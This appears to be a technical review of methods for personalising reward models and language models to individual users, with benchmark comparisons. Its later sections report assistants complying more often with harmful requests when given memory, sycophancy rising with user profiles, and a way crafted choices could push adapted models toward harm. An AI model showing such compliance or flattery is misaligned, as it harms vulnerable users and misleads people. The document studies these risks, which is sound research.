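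The bound limits error relative to the best mixture of the prototypes, which may still describe the user poorly. If one prototype's ideal summary has 100 words and the other's has 400, mixtures can represent any ideal length in between, but somebody who wants 600 words gets 400 at best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalise to users outside the range of the prototypes. Reward features are less restrictive because their weights can be negative, so they can represent a user who dislikes what everybody else likes.

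In a further test on images, a PAL model with one prototype, and so no personalisation, still beat the earlier state of the art. An advantage over an older reward model can therefore come from a better shared network. The researchers suspect that many public datasets contain little real disagreement because the raters had to follow strict instructions.

### A learned starting point

Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also gives each user a few weights on shared reward functions, usually just two. What it adds is a starting point, *w*<sub>0</sub>, from which a single gradient step should already help:

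$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

Here α is the step size and *L*<sub>u</sub> is the BTL loss on the user's choices. Suppose *w*<sub>0</sub> = (0.5, 0.5), and the response the user chose scores 2 higher than the rejected one on the first shared function and 1 lower on the second. The model gives this choice a probability of 62%. One step with α = 0.5 changes the weights to (0.88, 0.31) and raises the probability to 81%.

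Training follows a 2017 method called model-agnostic meta-learning:

1. Pick some users and split each one's choices into a context set (10%) and a target set (90%).
2. Starting from *w*<sub>0</sub>, take one gradient step on each user's context set.
3. Compute the loss on the user's target set with the adapted weights.
4. Change *w*<sub>0</sub> and the shared functions to reduce this loss, taking into account how they affect the step itself.

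A neural process trains on the same kind of split, but learns the whole procedure that turns a user's choices into a description of that user. Meta Reward Modeling uses gradient descent as the procedure and learns its starting point.

It also gives more weight to users whose choices are hard to predict. It multiplies each user's loss *L* by σ((*L* − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold, normally the median user loss in the batch, and γ = 0.5. If τ is 0.6, a user with a loss of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.60, and one with a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.40.

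Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy for new users on PRISM.

| Version | All users | Worst 10% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of weighted functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 36.1% |

The learned starting point contributed most. The extra weight on hard users added less than a point, perhaps partly because many of those users had scored low by chance. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test choices, the worst tenth of users would still average about 37% by chance. Cai and colleagues observed almost exactly that figure, and ten is a plausible number of test choices for a PRISM user.

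It is also unclear how much the model changes for each user. The paper specifies one adaptation step in training, with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If new users also got a single step, each of the two weights could only go up or down by about 0.001, giving only four possible reward models. Much of the gain could then come from better shared functions.

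### Merging experts

Cai and colleagues tested only a reward model. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bayesian pairwise merging, which adapts the language model that writes the text. The method starts with a library of LoRA "experts", each trained to score highly on one measure, such as clarity. The library had 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for describing images and 16 for writing stories. A user's model is a weighted average of the experts, and the user's choices determine the weights.

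For each choice, the method computes how much the two responses differ on every measure. It divides these differences by the largest of them, which gives a vector **d** with entries between −1 and 1. The probability that the user prefers the first response is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\tau}\right)$$

The weights **w** are non-negative and add up to 1, and τ is now a temperature that reflects how consistently the user chooses. If **d** = (1, −0.5), **w** = (0.7, 0.3) and τ = 0.2, the probability is 94%. Bayes' rule combines the choices with a prior that treats all measures alike, and the average of the resulting distribution over **w** gives the merging weights. Without any choices, the experts get equal weights.

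Each user needs at most 29 numbers, but the merged correction is as large as any other LoRA, so a server has to keep it or rebuild it from the library on request. Each LoRA correction is a product *BA*, and this method averages the *B*s and *A*s separately, which can cancel out corrections that agree. In a one-dimensional example, an expert with *B* = *A* = 1 and another with *B* = *A* = −1 both make a correction of 1, but the average *B* and the average *A* are both zero, so the merged model makes no correction.

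Language models simulated the users, following descriptions such as a doctor on a ward or a magazine editor, and also judged the results. With 100 choices, they chose the merged model over the equal mixture in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image descriptions and 64.3% for stories. As few as ten choices produced some gain.

Ten choices still leave most of the weights undetermined. Shen and colleagues proved that *n* choices can directly inform at most *n* independent directions in the space of weights, which has 28 dimensions for 29 experts. In simulations with 10 and 25 choices, their nominal 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time. But intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the choices had hardly reduced the uncertainty.

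The prior didn't clearly improve the text either. Users often preferred models whose weights came from the same formula without a prior. Another variant, which allowed negative weights and averaged the full corrections, did better than Bayesian merging in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. As with PAL, allowing only averages of existing experts may exclude what some users want, but the different way of averaging could also explain the result.

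*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training, either on other users or on the new one. It steers a model's internal activations with a few labelled examples, then uses the probability of the model's output tokens as a score. In the 2025 preprint, each example contains a prompt, a response and a label for whether the response meets some criterion. The method did better than ordinary few-shot prompting, and it beat GPT-4o on the researchers' own test of resistance to misleading reward signals. The criteria tested are general standards, however, so the results don't show how well the method would learn one person's taste.

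### Direct comparisons

Few studies have compared these approaches on the same choices. The table shows reward-model accuracy from Cai and colleagues and from Barreto and colleagues, and win rates from Shen and colleagues. The win rates compare only the two methods in their row. A dash means the study did not include that type of method.

| Test | Choices per test user | Ordinary BTL | One network pass | A few weights per user | Learned starting point | Fine-tuning per user |
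|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, accuracy | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | GPO 64.2%, VPL 64.0% | LoRe 63.1%, PAL 61.4% | 64.9% | – |
| TL;DR, 100 choices per training user, accuracy | 50 | 67.8% | GPO 68.0%, VPL 67.7% | LoRe 68.6%, PAL 65.9% | 69.0% | – |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training user, accuracy | 50 | 68.2% | GPO 68.6%, VPL 67.9% | LoRe 68.8%, PAL 66.7% | 69.5% | – |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | Users from training data | – | VPL 61.5% | Reward features 61.6% | – | – |
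| Radiology summaries, win rate | 100 | – | – | Merging 37.9% | – | DPO 62.1% |
| Radiology summaries, win rate | 500 | – | – | Merging 57.6% | – | DPO 42.4% |
| Image descriptions, win rate | 100 | – | – | Merging 7.9% | – | DPO 92.1% |
| Image descriptions, win rate | 500 | – | – | Merging 16.0% | – | DPO 84.0% |
| Stories, win rate | 100 | – | – | Merging 36.1% | – | DPO 63.9% |
| Stories, win rate | 500 | – | – | Merging 49.0% | – | DPO 51.0% |

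On real people's choices, the adaptation methods differ by a few points at most, and several do no better than a generic reward model. Meta Reward Modeling scores highest in all three rows, 0.7 to 1.3 points above the ordinary BTL model. Cai and colleagues report larger gains over the best competing method, but for a version that uses newer embeddings than most of the competing methods did. The reward model that supplies those embeddings was almost 2 points more accurate on TL;DR before any training.

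Cai and colleagues also varied the number of choices from each new user. GPO and VPL did better than PAL and LoRe when there were few choices, and LoRe improved noticeably only with more. This fits the expectation that one pass through a trained network works better with the first few choices, and that the gap closes with more choices when weights are fitted to each user.

The equal results for VPL and reward features on UltraFeedback are weaker evidence. Barreto and colleagues reproduced the test as closely as they could, then compared their own result with VPL's published figure. All the users were in the training data, so the comparison doesn't measure adaptation to new users.

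The win rates are the only results in the table for true fine-tuning on each user's choices. DPO started from the basic language model, without the library of experts, but won four of the six comparisons with merging, lost one and tied one. A hundred choices were therefore enough for per-user training to compete with merging, a much more restricted method. But Shen and colleagues kept only choices that the simulated user repeated when they reversed the order of the responses, so a real person's hundred choices would be noisier.

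DPO's win rate fell on all three tasks between 100 and 500 choices, although it should have benefited more than merging from the extra choices because it can change far more weights. On radiology summaries, merging gained almost 20 points against DPO but didn't improve against the equal mixture (its win rate went from 91.7% to 88.4%). DPO may therefore have become worse on that task, perhaps because the training settings didn't suit the larger datasets. Fine-tuning can continue to improve with more choices where a fixed description of the user can't, but that improvement isn't guaranteed.

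No published test seems to compare NP-BTL or NP-DPO with a LoRA trained on the same user's choices, or with reward features, PAL or Meta Reward Modeling. The closest comparison in the original experiments was with a dedicated model for each kind of user. *CoPL* (2025) gave VPL and PAL the same 8 or 16 choices from each of 100 new users, but its upper bound was again a separate reward function for each group. *PerSPL* (2026) compared GPO, VPL, PAL, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling on the same labelled choices from four datasets, but did not include NP-BTL or a model fine-tuned separately for each user.

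The two approaches can be combined. Lee and colleagues store fitted weights for users in the training data, while their encoder computes a new user's weights in one pass. A system could also start with an encoder's estimate of a new user's weights, then fit them by gradient descent once the user had made enough choices. Testing when to switch would require many choices from each person, but the median in PRISM is 22.

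## Tests with real people, 2025 and 2026

The largest gains from adaptation have come with simulated users, who follow a rule or a written description. On real people's choices, the same methods have often gained little or nothing over a generic reward model. Researchers measure success in three ways, and success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. Most count how often a model predicts which of two existing responses a person chose. Some have a judge, usually another language model, compare texts that the adapted model wrote. Few ask the users themselves whether they prefer the adapted text.

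### Choices in the prompt

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked real users to judge text written for them. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts the user's choices in the language model's input as text, before the new question. Training follows the neural-process scheme, and each step takes its context and target choices from one simulated user.

The method has no user embedding. NP-DPO has to compress everything it learns about a user into 256 numbers, whereas this model can refer to every word of the user's choices as it writes. The drawback is a longer input, since eight choices between pairs of 250-word responses add about 4,000 words to every request. The order of the choices can also affect the output, because a language model reads them in sequence.

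For most experiments, Singh and colleagues used a variant of DPO called IPO, which minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here *x* is the whole input, including the user's choices. This loss is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 150.

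In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user based on their choices, then answers the question. Training favours descriptions close to the one that defined the simulated user. A system could shorten the input by storing the model's description and using it in place of the choices.

### Building the simulated users

Singh and colleagues generated about 1.4 million examples for three tasks: media reviews (Reviews), explanations (ELIX) and everyday questions (Roleplay). Roleplay has 1,500 invented people, each with an age, a gender, a region and a longer description. GPT-4o wrote the questions.

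Ordinary sampling produced responses that were too alike to reveal much about a user. The researchers therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write a response for each viewpoint. For a question about learning to cook, one response might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. The average similarity between responses fell from 0.94 with ordinary sampling from one model to 0.71 when several models wrote the responses.

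The descriptions also left many choices open. If a description didn't mention food, the labelling model might choose a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to justify the pick. This lowered the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. An entropy of 0.64 corresponds to picking the same response about 67% of the time, and 0.13 to about 97%. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs whose label changed.

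This makes the data easier to learn from, but probably makes the simulated users more consistent than people are. Because the added details are random, they may not fit together the way one person's tastes do. Singh and colleagues see the randomness as a protection against stereotypes, but it could also keep the model from learning real correlations, such as between tastes in food and travel, that would help it generalise from a few choices.

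### Win rates with simulated users

GPT-4o, given the user's description, compared each method's responses with those of the unadapted model, Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the win rates on Roleplay for new users and new questions.

| Method | Win rate over the unadapted model |
|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Choices in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
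| Ordinary IPO, no information about the user | 72.4% |
| Few-shot preference optimisation | 82.6% |
| Few-shot preference optimisation with a written description | 90.3% |
| Unadapted model given the true description | 90.9% |

A model given ordinary preference training, which ignores who is asking, won 72.4% of comparisons. Some of the training responses came from much larger models, so training on them may improve a small model's answers for everybody. Personalisation raised the win rate by another 10 points, or 18 with the written description.

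The win rate of few-shot preference optimisation was 65.7% with one choice, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four. It beat the model that had no information about the user only when given eight choices.

The paper's headline win rate of 87% is an average over simulated users in all three tasks. On ELIX, the method won 97.8% of comparisons for users at five levels of education and 91.8% for a more varied set of 550 users. But these preferences were easy to satisfy, since the unadapted model won 92.4% and 81.4%, respectively, with the users' choices in its prompt.

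### Fifty participants

Singh and colleagues recruited 50people through Prolific, a website for research participants, split evenly by gender and continent. Each person first chose between two responses for each of nine questions, and these choices served as the context set. For 11 further questions, they compared an adapted response with one from a baseline model. The questions asked for everyday recommendations and avoided political and moral values. The researchers also told the unadapted model to match the adapted model's average length and plain formatting, and made sure that both responses offered the same number of viewpoints.

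Participants preferred the adapted model's response to the unadapted model's in 68.2% of comparisons (± 1.9 points). They preferred it to the response of a model trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning in 72.3% (± 1.3 points). The overall win rate is 70%, while the first version of *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reported 72%.

The reported p-value of about 6 in a billion comes from a test that treats every comparison as independent, although each person made 11 of them. If there were 550 comparisons, with a win rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.2 between answers by the same person, the standard error would be 3.4 points instead of 2.0, and the 95% interval would run from 63% to 77%. The participants' preference for the adapted text is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

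It is less clear how much of the adapted model's advantage over the unadapted model comes from the participants' own choices. In tests with simulated users, ordinary IPO beat the unadapted model more often than the adapted model did with these participants. The participants never compared the adapted responses with those of an ordinary IPO model, or with responses adapted to somebody else's choices. Either comparison would have helped separate the effect of personalisation from a general improvement in the text.

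### Predicting real users' choices

Ryan and colleagues tested several other methods on the same Chatbot Arena and PRISM data as GPO. After filtering, Chatbot Arena had 1,338 choices and 89 users in its test group, and PRISM had 16,705 choices and 378 users in its test group.

SynthesizeMe adapts to a user through prompts. A language model reads some of the user's choices, suggests why the user might have preferred one response, and predicts which one they chose. The method keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, writes a persona from them, and adds some of the user's choices as examples. It generates ten sets of explanations, and later ten sets of examples, and each time keeps the set that best predicts a separate fifth of the user's choices. A typical Arena user has seven choices, so each selection among ten sets is based on just one or two.

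In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated most of the comparison on the same data. The table gives both sets of accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The errors for 2025 are 95% intervals. Those for 2026 are standard errors over five runs, so 95% intervals for 2026 would be about twice as wide as the errors shown.

| Method | Arena, 2025 | Arena, 2026 | PRISM, 2025 | PRISM, 2026 |
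|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 56.4 ± 2.2% | 52.8 ± 1.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |
| The same, with demographic details | – | – | 54.1 ± 1.2% | 53.0 ± 0.6% |
| The same, with notes from earlier conversations | 58.1 ± 4.1% | – | 54.2 ± 1.2% | – |
| The same, with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 61.1 ± 2.0% | 55.2 ± 1.3% | 54.7 ± 0.9% |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 57.9 ± 2.2% | 56.5 ± 1.2% | 57.3 ± 1.1% |
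| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.1 ± 2.6% | 58.2 ± 1.8% | 58.3 ± 0.7% |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 57.3 ± 2.5% | 54.2 ± 1.7% | 56.7 ± 1.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 67.2 ± 2.1% | 64.3 ± 1.7% | 63.3 ± 0.6% |
| Ordinary reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3% | 69.8 ± 2.0% | 62.7 ± 1.7% | 62.8 ± 0.9% |
| P-GenRM | – | 72.7 ± 1.9% | – | 65.3 ± 0.6% |

The two studies agree closely. VPL had reached 75% with two kinds of simulated users but stayed below 59% with real ones. With a smaller Llama model, VPL scored 56.7 ± 5.8% on Arena and 58.3 ± 1.8% on PRISM, while PAL scored 60.6 ± 5.6% on Arena and 56.8 ± 1.8% on PRISM. The ordinary reward model did better than both, though it had far more training data. Adding SynthesizeMe to the ordinary reward model made no clear difference.

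Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against the sentence or two that each PRISM user had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56.1% of the personas from the 70-billion-parameter model strongly matched what their user had written, compared with 46–47% when the researchers paired personas with random users. The personas therefore contained some information specific to the individual, but much of their content could also have described other users.

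One result is far outside the range in the table. Singh and colleagues report that few-shot preference optimisation predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 61.7% for ordinary IPO. They don't describe how they separated context choices from targets, which matters because PRISM users often compared several responses to the same message, and four responses produce six pairs. If the context shows that a user preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer a preference for A over C without knowing anything about the user's tastes. Ryan and colleagues ordered each user's conversations by time before splitting them, to prevent leaks. The 82.8% result is weak evidence of adaptation until somebody repeats it with such a split.

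### P-GenRM and new users

P-GenRM was the only method in the table to beat the ordinary reward model on both datasets. For each request, it writes a description of the user that fits the situation, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each response. It first learned from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ranking the user's chosen response higher and for criteria that covered the user's known preferences.

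It beat the ordinary reward model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, or about two to two and a half standard errors. Zhang and colleagues raised its accuracy to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM by averaging 24 sets of scores, 16 based on the user's own preferences and eight on those of similar users. When they used only the eight sets based on similar users, accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%. This is some of the best evidence that a real person's own choices improve predictions, because the choices of people with similar tastes were a poor substitute.

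The researchers also tested P-GenRM for new users with little feedback on LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions. The dataset doesn't include users' choices between responses, so six language models wrote responses and three others ranked them using criteria for each user. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those three models' rankings, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 0.581 for SynthesizeMe.

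A correlation between two rankings of six items can only change in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057, and every single-topic figure in the paper is one of the possible values. An average over many users would rarely equal one of them, so each figure is probably the correlation between two overall rankings of the six models, not between rankings for individual users. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3-235B on two topics and one step behind on the third. No real user judged any of these responses, so the test gives little evidence of how well P-GenRM adapts to a new person.

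None of these studies tested NP-BTL or NP-DPO, so there is no direct evidence here of how either model would do with real people.

### Responses written to fit a person

Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 LaMP-QA questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with about five points that an answer for that user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover these points and another to avoid them, and the first automatically counts as the one the user prefers.

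Five annotators divided the responses among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5. The preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for covering the user's points, depending on the topic, and the others averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The researchers rewrote unsatisfactory responses in 156 pairs, and then again in 26 pairs. The scores confirm that the responses differ as intended, but the users themselves never chose between them.

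The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred response 72.4% to 75.9% of the time. Most other reward models scored between 60% and 75%, and VPL scored between 58.3% and 67.3%. The 95% intervals are about 3 points either way for the conventional reward models. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But the models received no information about the user in these tests, so the accuracies mostly measure how far a user's needs overlap with general quality. The overlap is considerable, since annotators also rated the preferred responses 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness.

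Another experiment did supply the user's earlier questions, but adding them directly to the input made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of points the user would probably want covered. When the reward models received the list of points the user actually wanted, their accuracy was nearly perfect. The main difficulty is therefore working out what the user wants, rather than checking whether a response provides it.

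### From predictions to better text

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that predict preferences more accurately lead to better text. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then judged how well the results covered each user's points.

| Accuracy measured on | Rank correlation, best of 16 | Rank correlation, reinforcement learning |
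|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM choices | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Ma and colleagues describe the link for their own benchmark as strong. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so all six correlations are compatible with no relationship. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.80 in the POPI experiments, but it was between the implicit accuracy of policies and the text those same policies generated, and the users were simulated.

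Even a reliable link would only connect predictions with a language model's judgment. Of these studies, only the one with 50 participants asked people about text written for them, and they compared two responses at a time in a single session. No study has tested whether people are more satisfied with an adapted assistant after weeks of use.

### Why gains shrink with real users

Real people's choices are noisier than those of simulated users. If people pick the response they like less with probability *e*, a model that is right about their true preferences with probability *a* has a measured accuracy of

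$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With *e* = 0.2, an improvement in *a* from 75% to 85% raises measured accuracy only from 65% to 71%.

Many choices also have little to do with personal taste. Among users who had made at least five choices, Ryan and colleagues filtered out uncontroversial prompts and choices, which removed 87% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 68% in PRISM. The filters relied on language models, so these figures do not directly measure how often people agree. But an assistant in everyday use would face the unfiltered mixture, and the effect of low conflict rates suggests that personalisation has less to add there.

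Preferences can also change with the topic. Somebody may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice on Chatbot Arena, but it didn't improve in the same way on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because PRISM users had only five or six conversations, so extra choices often concerned topics already covered by earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues used o3 to compare SynthesizeMe's fixed persona with one written for the current request. Writing the persona for the request raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.9% on PRISM and from 67.7% to 69.1% on Arena, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

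Real people differ in many more ways than the two kinds of user in the early experiments. Ryan and colleagues sorted their Arena personas into 13 groups, such as people who want analytical depth, practical advice or humour, but in their test of PAL they represented each user as a mixture of just two prototypes. Zhang and colleagues used 50 groups of users for P-GenRM, whose accuracy improved substantially as the number of groups rose to 50, then levelled off.

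## Whether adapted behaviour stays within safe bounds

A model that predicts a user's choices accurately isn't always doing well. Some people prefer responses that would harm them or somebody else, and successful adaptation gives them more such responses. A safe bound is a limit on behaviour that holds whatever the context set contains. An example is a cap *b* on the probability of a harmful response to a prompt *x*:

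$$\pi(H \mid x, C) \le b \quad \text{for every context set } C$$

Here *H* is the set of harmful responses. A low average rate of harmful responses does not bound the rate for each context set. If one context set in a thousand always leads to harmful responses and the others never do, the average is only 0.1%, but a user with that context set has no protection.

### Harmful preferences

Zhao and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPO can align a model with a group's preferences "even if those preferences are harmful". They also warned that tailored responses could help someone persuade members of a group to act unethically, and that fitting a group's opinions may make a model less harmless or less helpful. They did not measure these risks.

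Kobalczyk and colleagues write that safe and reliable deployment of NP-DPO would require experiments with larger datasets and models. They measured how accurately it predicted users' choices, but not whether any response was harmful. Their main test also shows that adapting to users can conflict with other standards, such as honesty. Half of the simulated users chose by helpfulness, and adapting to them successfully meant favouring the less honest response every time, apart from ties.

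The training objective treats a preference for dishonest answers the same way as a preference for short ones. The reward model by Hong and colleagues, which reads the choices as text, followed reversed safety labels up to 89% of the time. That model is not a neural process with a user embedding, but NP-BTL's objective rewards the same behaviour whenever the training data contain users who prefer unsafe answers.

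An encoder turns any context set into an embedding, even a set of choices that no ordinary user would make, and the decoder may never have trained on embeddings like it. Someone could deliberately choose responses that push the model towards harmful behaviour, or insert choices into another person's record. Averaging reduces the effect of one odd choice among ten, but it doesn't help if all ten push the model in the same direction. Tests on typical users therefore can't establish a bound on how the model will behave for every context set.

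### What selecting among samples allows

None of the papers on neural-process reward models or policies states a bound of this kind. The limits below are simple derivations from how the methods work, not published results about them.

The simplest case is a general language model that writes *n* responses, from which an adapted reward model picks one. Suppose the general model's probability of writing a harmful response to this prompt is *p*. The user can receive a harmful response only if at least one of the *n* samples is harmful, so

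$$P(\text{harmful}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

With *p* = 0.01% and *n* = 16, the probability is at most 0.16%. This bound holds for any context set and any reward model, even one that ranks every harmful response first, because the user's choices don't influence what the general model writes. If a system also puts those choices in the prompt, *p* can change and the bound no longer applies.

The bound is only useful when *p* is small. If the general model responds harmfully to a prompt 5% of the time, selecting from 16 samples could raise that to 56%. Averaging *p* over all prompts can hide such cases. The bound doesn't apply to methods that select tokens instead of whole responses. Picking the better of two sampled tokens at every step can double the probability of each token, which multiplies the probability of a particular 100-token response by up to 2<sup>100</sup>.

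### What a KL penalty allows

Suppose instead that a policy is optimal for one user's rewards under a KL penalty of weight β, and that all the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exact solution of the RLHF objective, with its normalising constant *Z* written out, is then

$$\pi(y\mid x,C)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,C)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y,C)/\beta}\big]$$

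Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so *Z* is at least 1 and the numerator is at most exp(1/β) times the reference probability. The policy therefore makes any response, or set of responses, at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does.

The worst case is a user whose reward is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others. The table shows what happens if the reference policy's probability of a harmful response is 0.01%.

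| β | Largest possible factor | Probability of harm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% |

β would have to be about 0.36 for the bound to be as strict as selection among 16 samples. At 0.05, the value Kobalczyk and colleagues used for NP-DPO, the bound is too loose to be useful.

It doesn't strictly apply to NP-DPO, because nothing keeps DPO's implicit reward between 0 and 1. The win probabilities that Poddar and colleagues used as rewards in their control tasks are in that range. But a trained network only approximates the optimal policy, and the derivation doesn't bound how far the network may be from that policy when the context set is unlike those in training.

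A penalty averaged over users gives even less protection to any one of them. Raising a response's probability from 0.01% to 100% requires a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If this happens for one user in a thousand and the policy doesn't change for anyone else, the average divergence is 0.009 nats. Capping the divergence separately for every user and prompt would limit each user's risk, but only loosely. A cap of 0.1 nats lets the probability of harm rise from 0.01% to 2.3%, and a cap of 1 nat lets it rise to about 15.5%.

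NP-DPO uses FiLM to scale and shift the language model's activations, with no stated limit on the size of these changes. The scales and shifts are linear functions of the user embedding, so a larger embedding can produce larger changes. Even small changes to activations could add up over a long response. If adaptation changes each token's log-probability by at most ε, a response of *T* tokens becomes at most exp(ε*T*) times as likely. For 200 tokens, this bound is 7.4 when ε is 0.01 and 485 million when ε is 0.1.

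### Restricting the context set

A developer can also limit what users put into the context set. If every user answers the same ten questions, each with two fixed responses, there are only 1,024 possible context sets, so the developer could test every adapted policy.

To show with 95% confidence, for all 1,024 policies at once, that each produces harmful responses less than 0.1% of the time, testers would need about 9,900 responses from each policy, none of them harmful. That is about 10 million responses in total, which is expensive but possible. The result would cover only prompts like those in the test, and ten fixed questions can't reveal much about people whose tastes differ in ways the questions don't cover. If users can submit choices between any two texts, the number of possible context sets is practically unlimited, so no test can cover them all.

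### Harmful compliance in assistants with memory

Most published measurements are of assistants that adapt to a user by other means. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them for later requests. The stored facts were harmless, such as the user's routines, hobbies and plans. In one example, the assistant mistook a harmful request for a question about campfires because it had stored the fact that the user went hiking.

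The researchers used conversation histories for ten invented people and harmful requests in eight categories, such as self-harm, financial crime and abuse. They combined five language models with five memory systems, each set to retrieve three memories, and compared each combination with the same model without memory. They used an automatic detector, which they checked against human judgments, to count how often the models complied with harmful requests.

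| Language model | Harmful compliance without memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Compliance rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memory. When Guo and colleagues added memories of harmless conversations on a theme such as depression or lack of money, compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme.

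The rise in compliance also differed between users. In a harder test, the researchers rephrased harmful requests the way each invented person might put them. With Qwen3-235B and one of the memory systems, compliance rose most for Deborah, who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It rose only slightly for Evan, who mostly talked about daily routines. Two invented people don't establish a pattern, but the result suggests that an average over users can hide the risk to the people who most need protection.

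### Sycophancy

An adapted model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it ought to correct, qualify or resist.

Fourteen language models responded to 3,298 messages that invite agreement, each written for a particular invented user. Each model responded once without any personal information and once with a one-paragraph profile of the intended user directly before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

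A profile of a different user had little effect, so the increase came from information about the right person and not from having a profile in the prompt. Few of the studies of personalised text include a control like this. The profile also had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message, adding 3.87 points instead of 6.97.

Even without a user profile, the models were much more sycophantic towards users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. They agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of these users' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement.

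Whether people prefer agreeable responses also matters for a method that learns from their choices. In Chatbot Arena, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The gap between these shares was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent diverse values, the same gap was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

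People in general don't reliably reward flattery, but some individuals do, and a method like NP-BTL adapts to individuals. If a user consistently picks the response that agrees with them, a good encoder should detect that pattern. The model would then become more sycophantic towards that user, and its accuracy on the target set would go up.

### Safety losses in reward models

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether personalisation damages abilities that every user needs, an effect they call a personalisation tax. They compared eight methods on three datasets and used RewardBench, a general test of reward models, to check chat quality, reasoning and safety. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

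None of the three datasets was built around harmful requests. One covers differences in expertise, informativeness and style, another records people's choices between summaries, and the third uses existing reward models to simulate users. Training a reward model on one person's harmless tastes can apparently be enough to weaken its ability to recognise unsafe responses.

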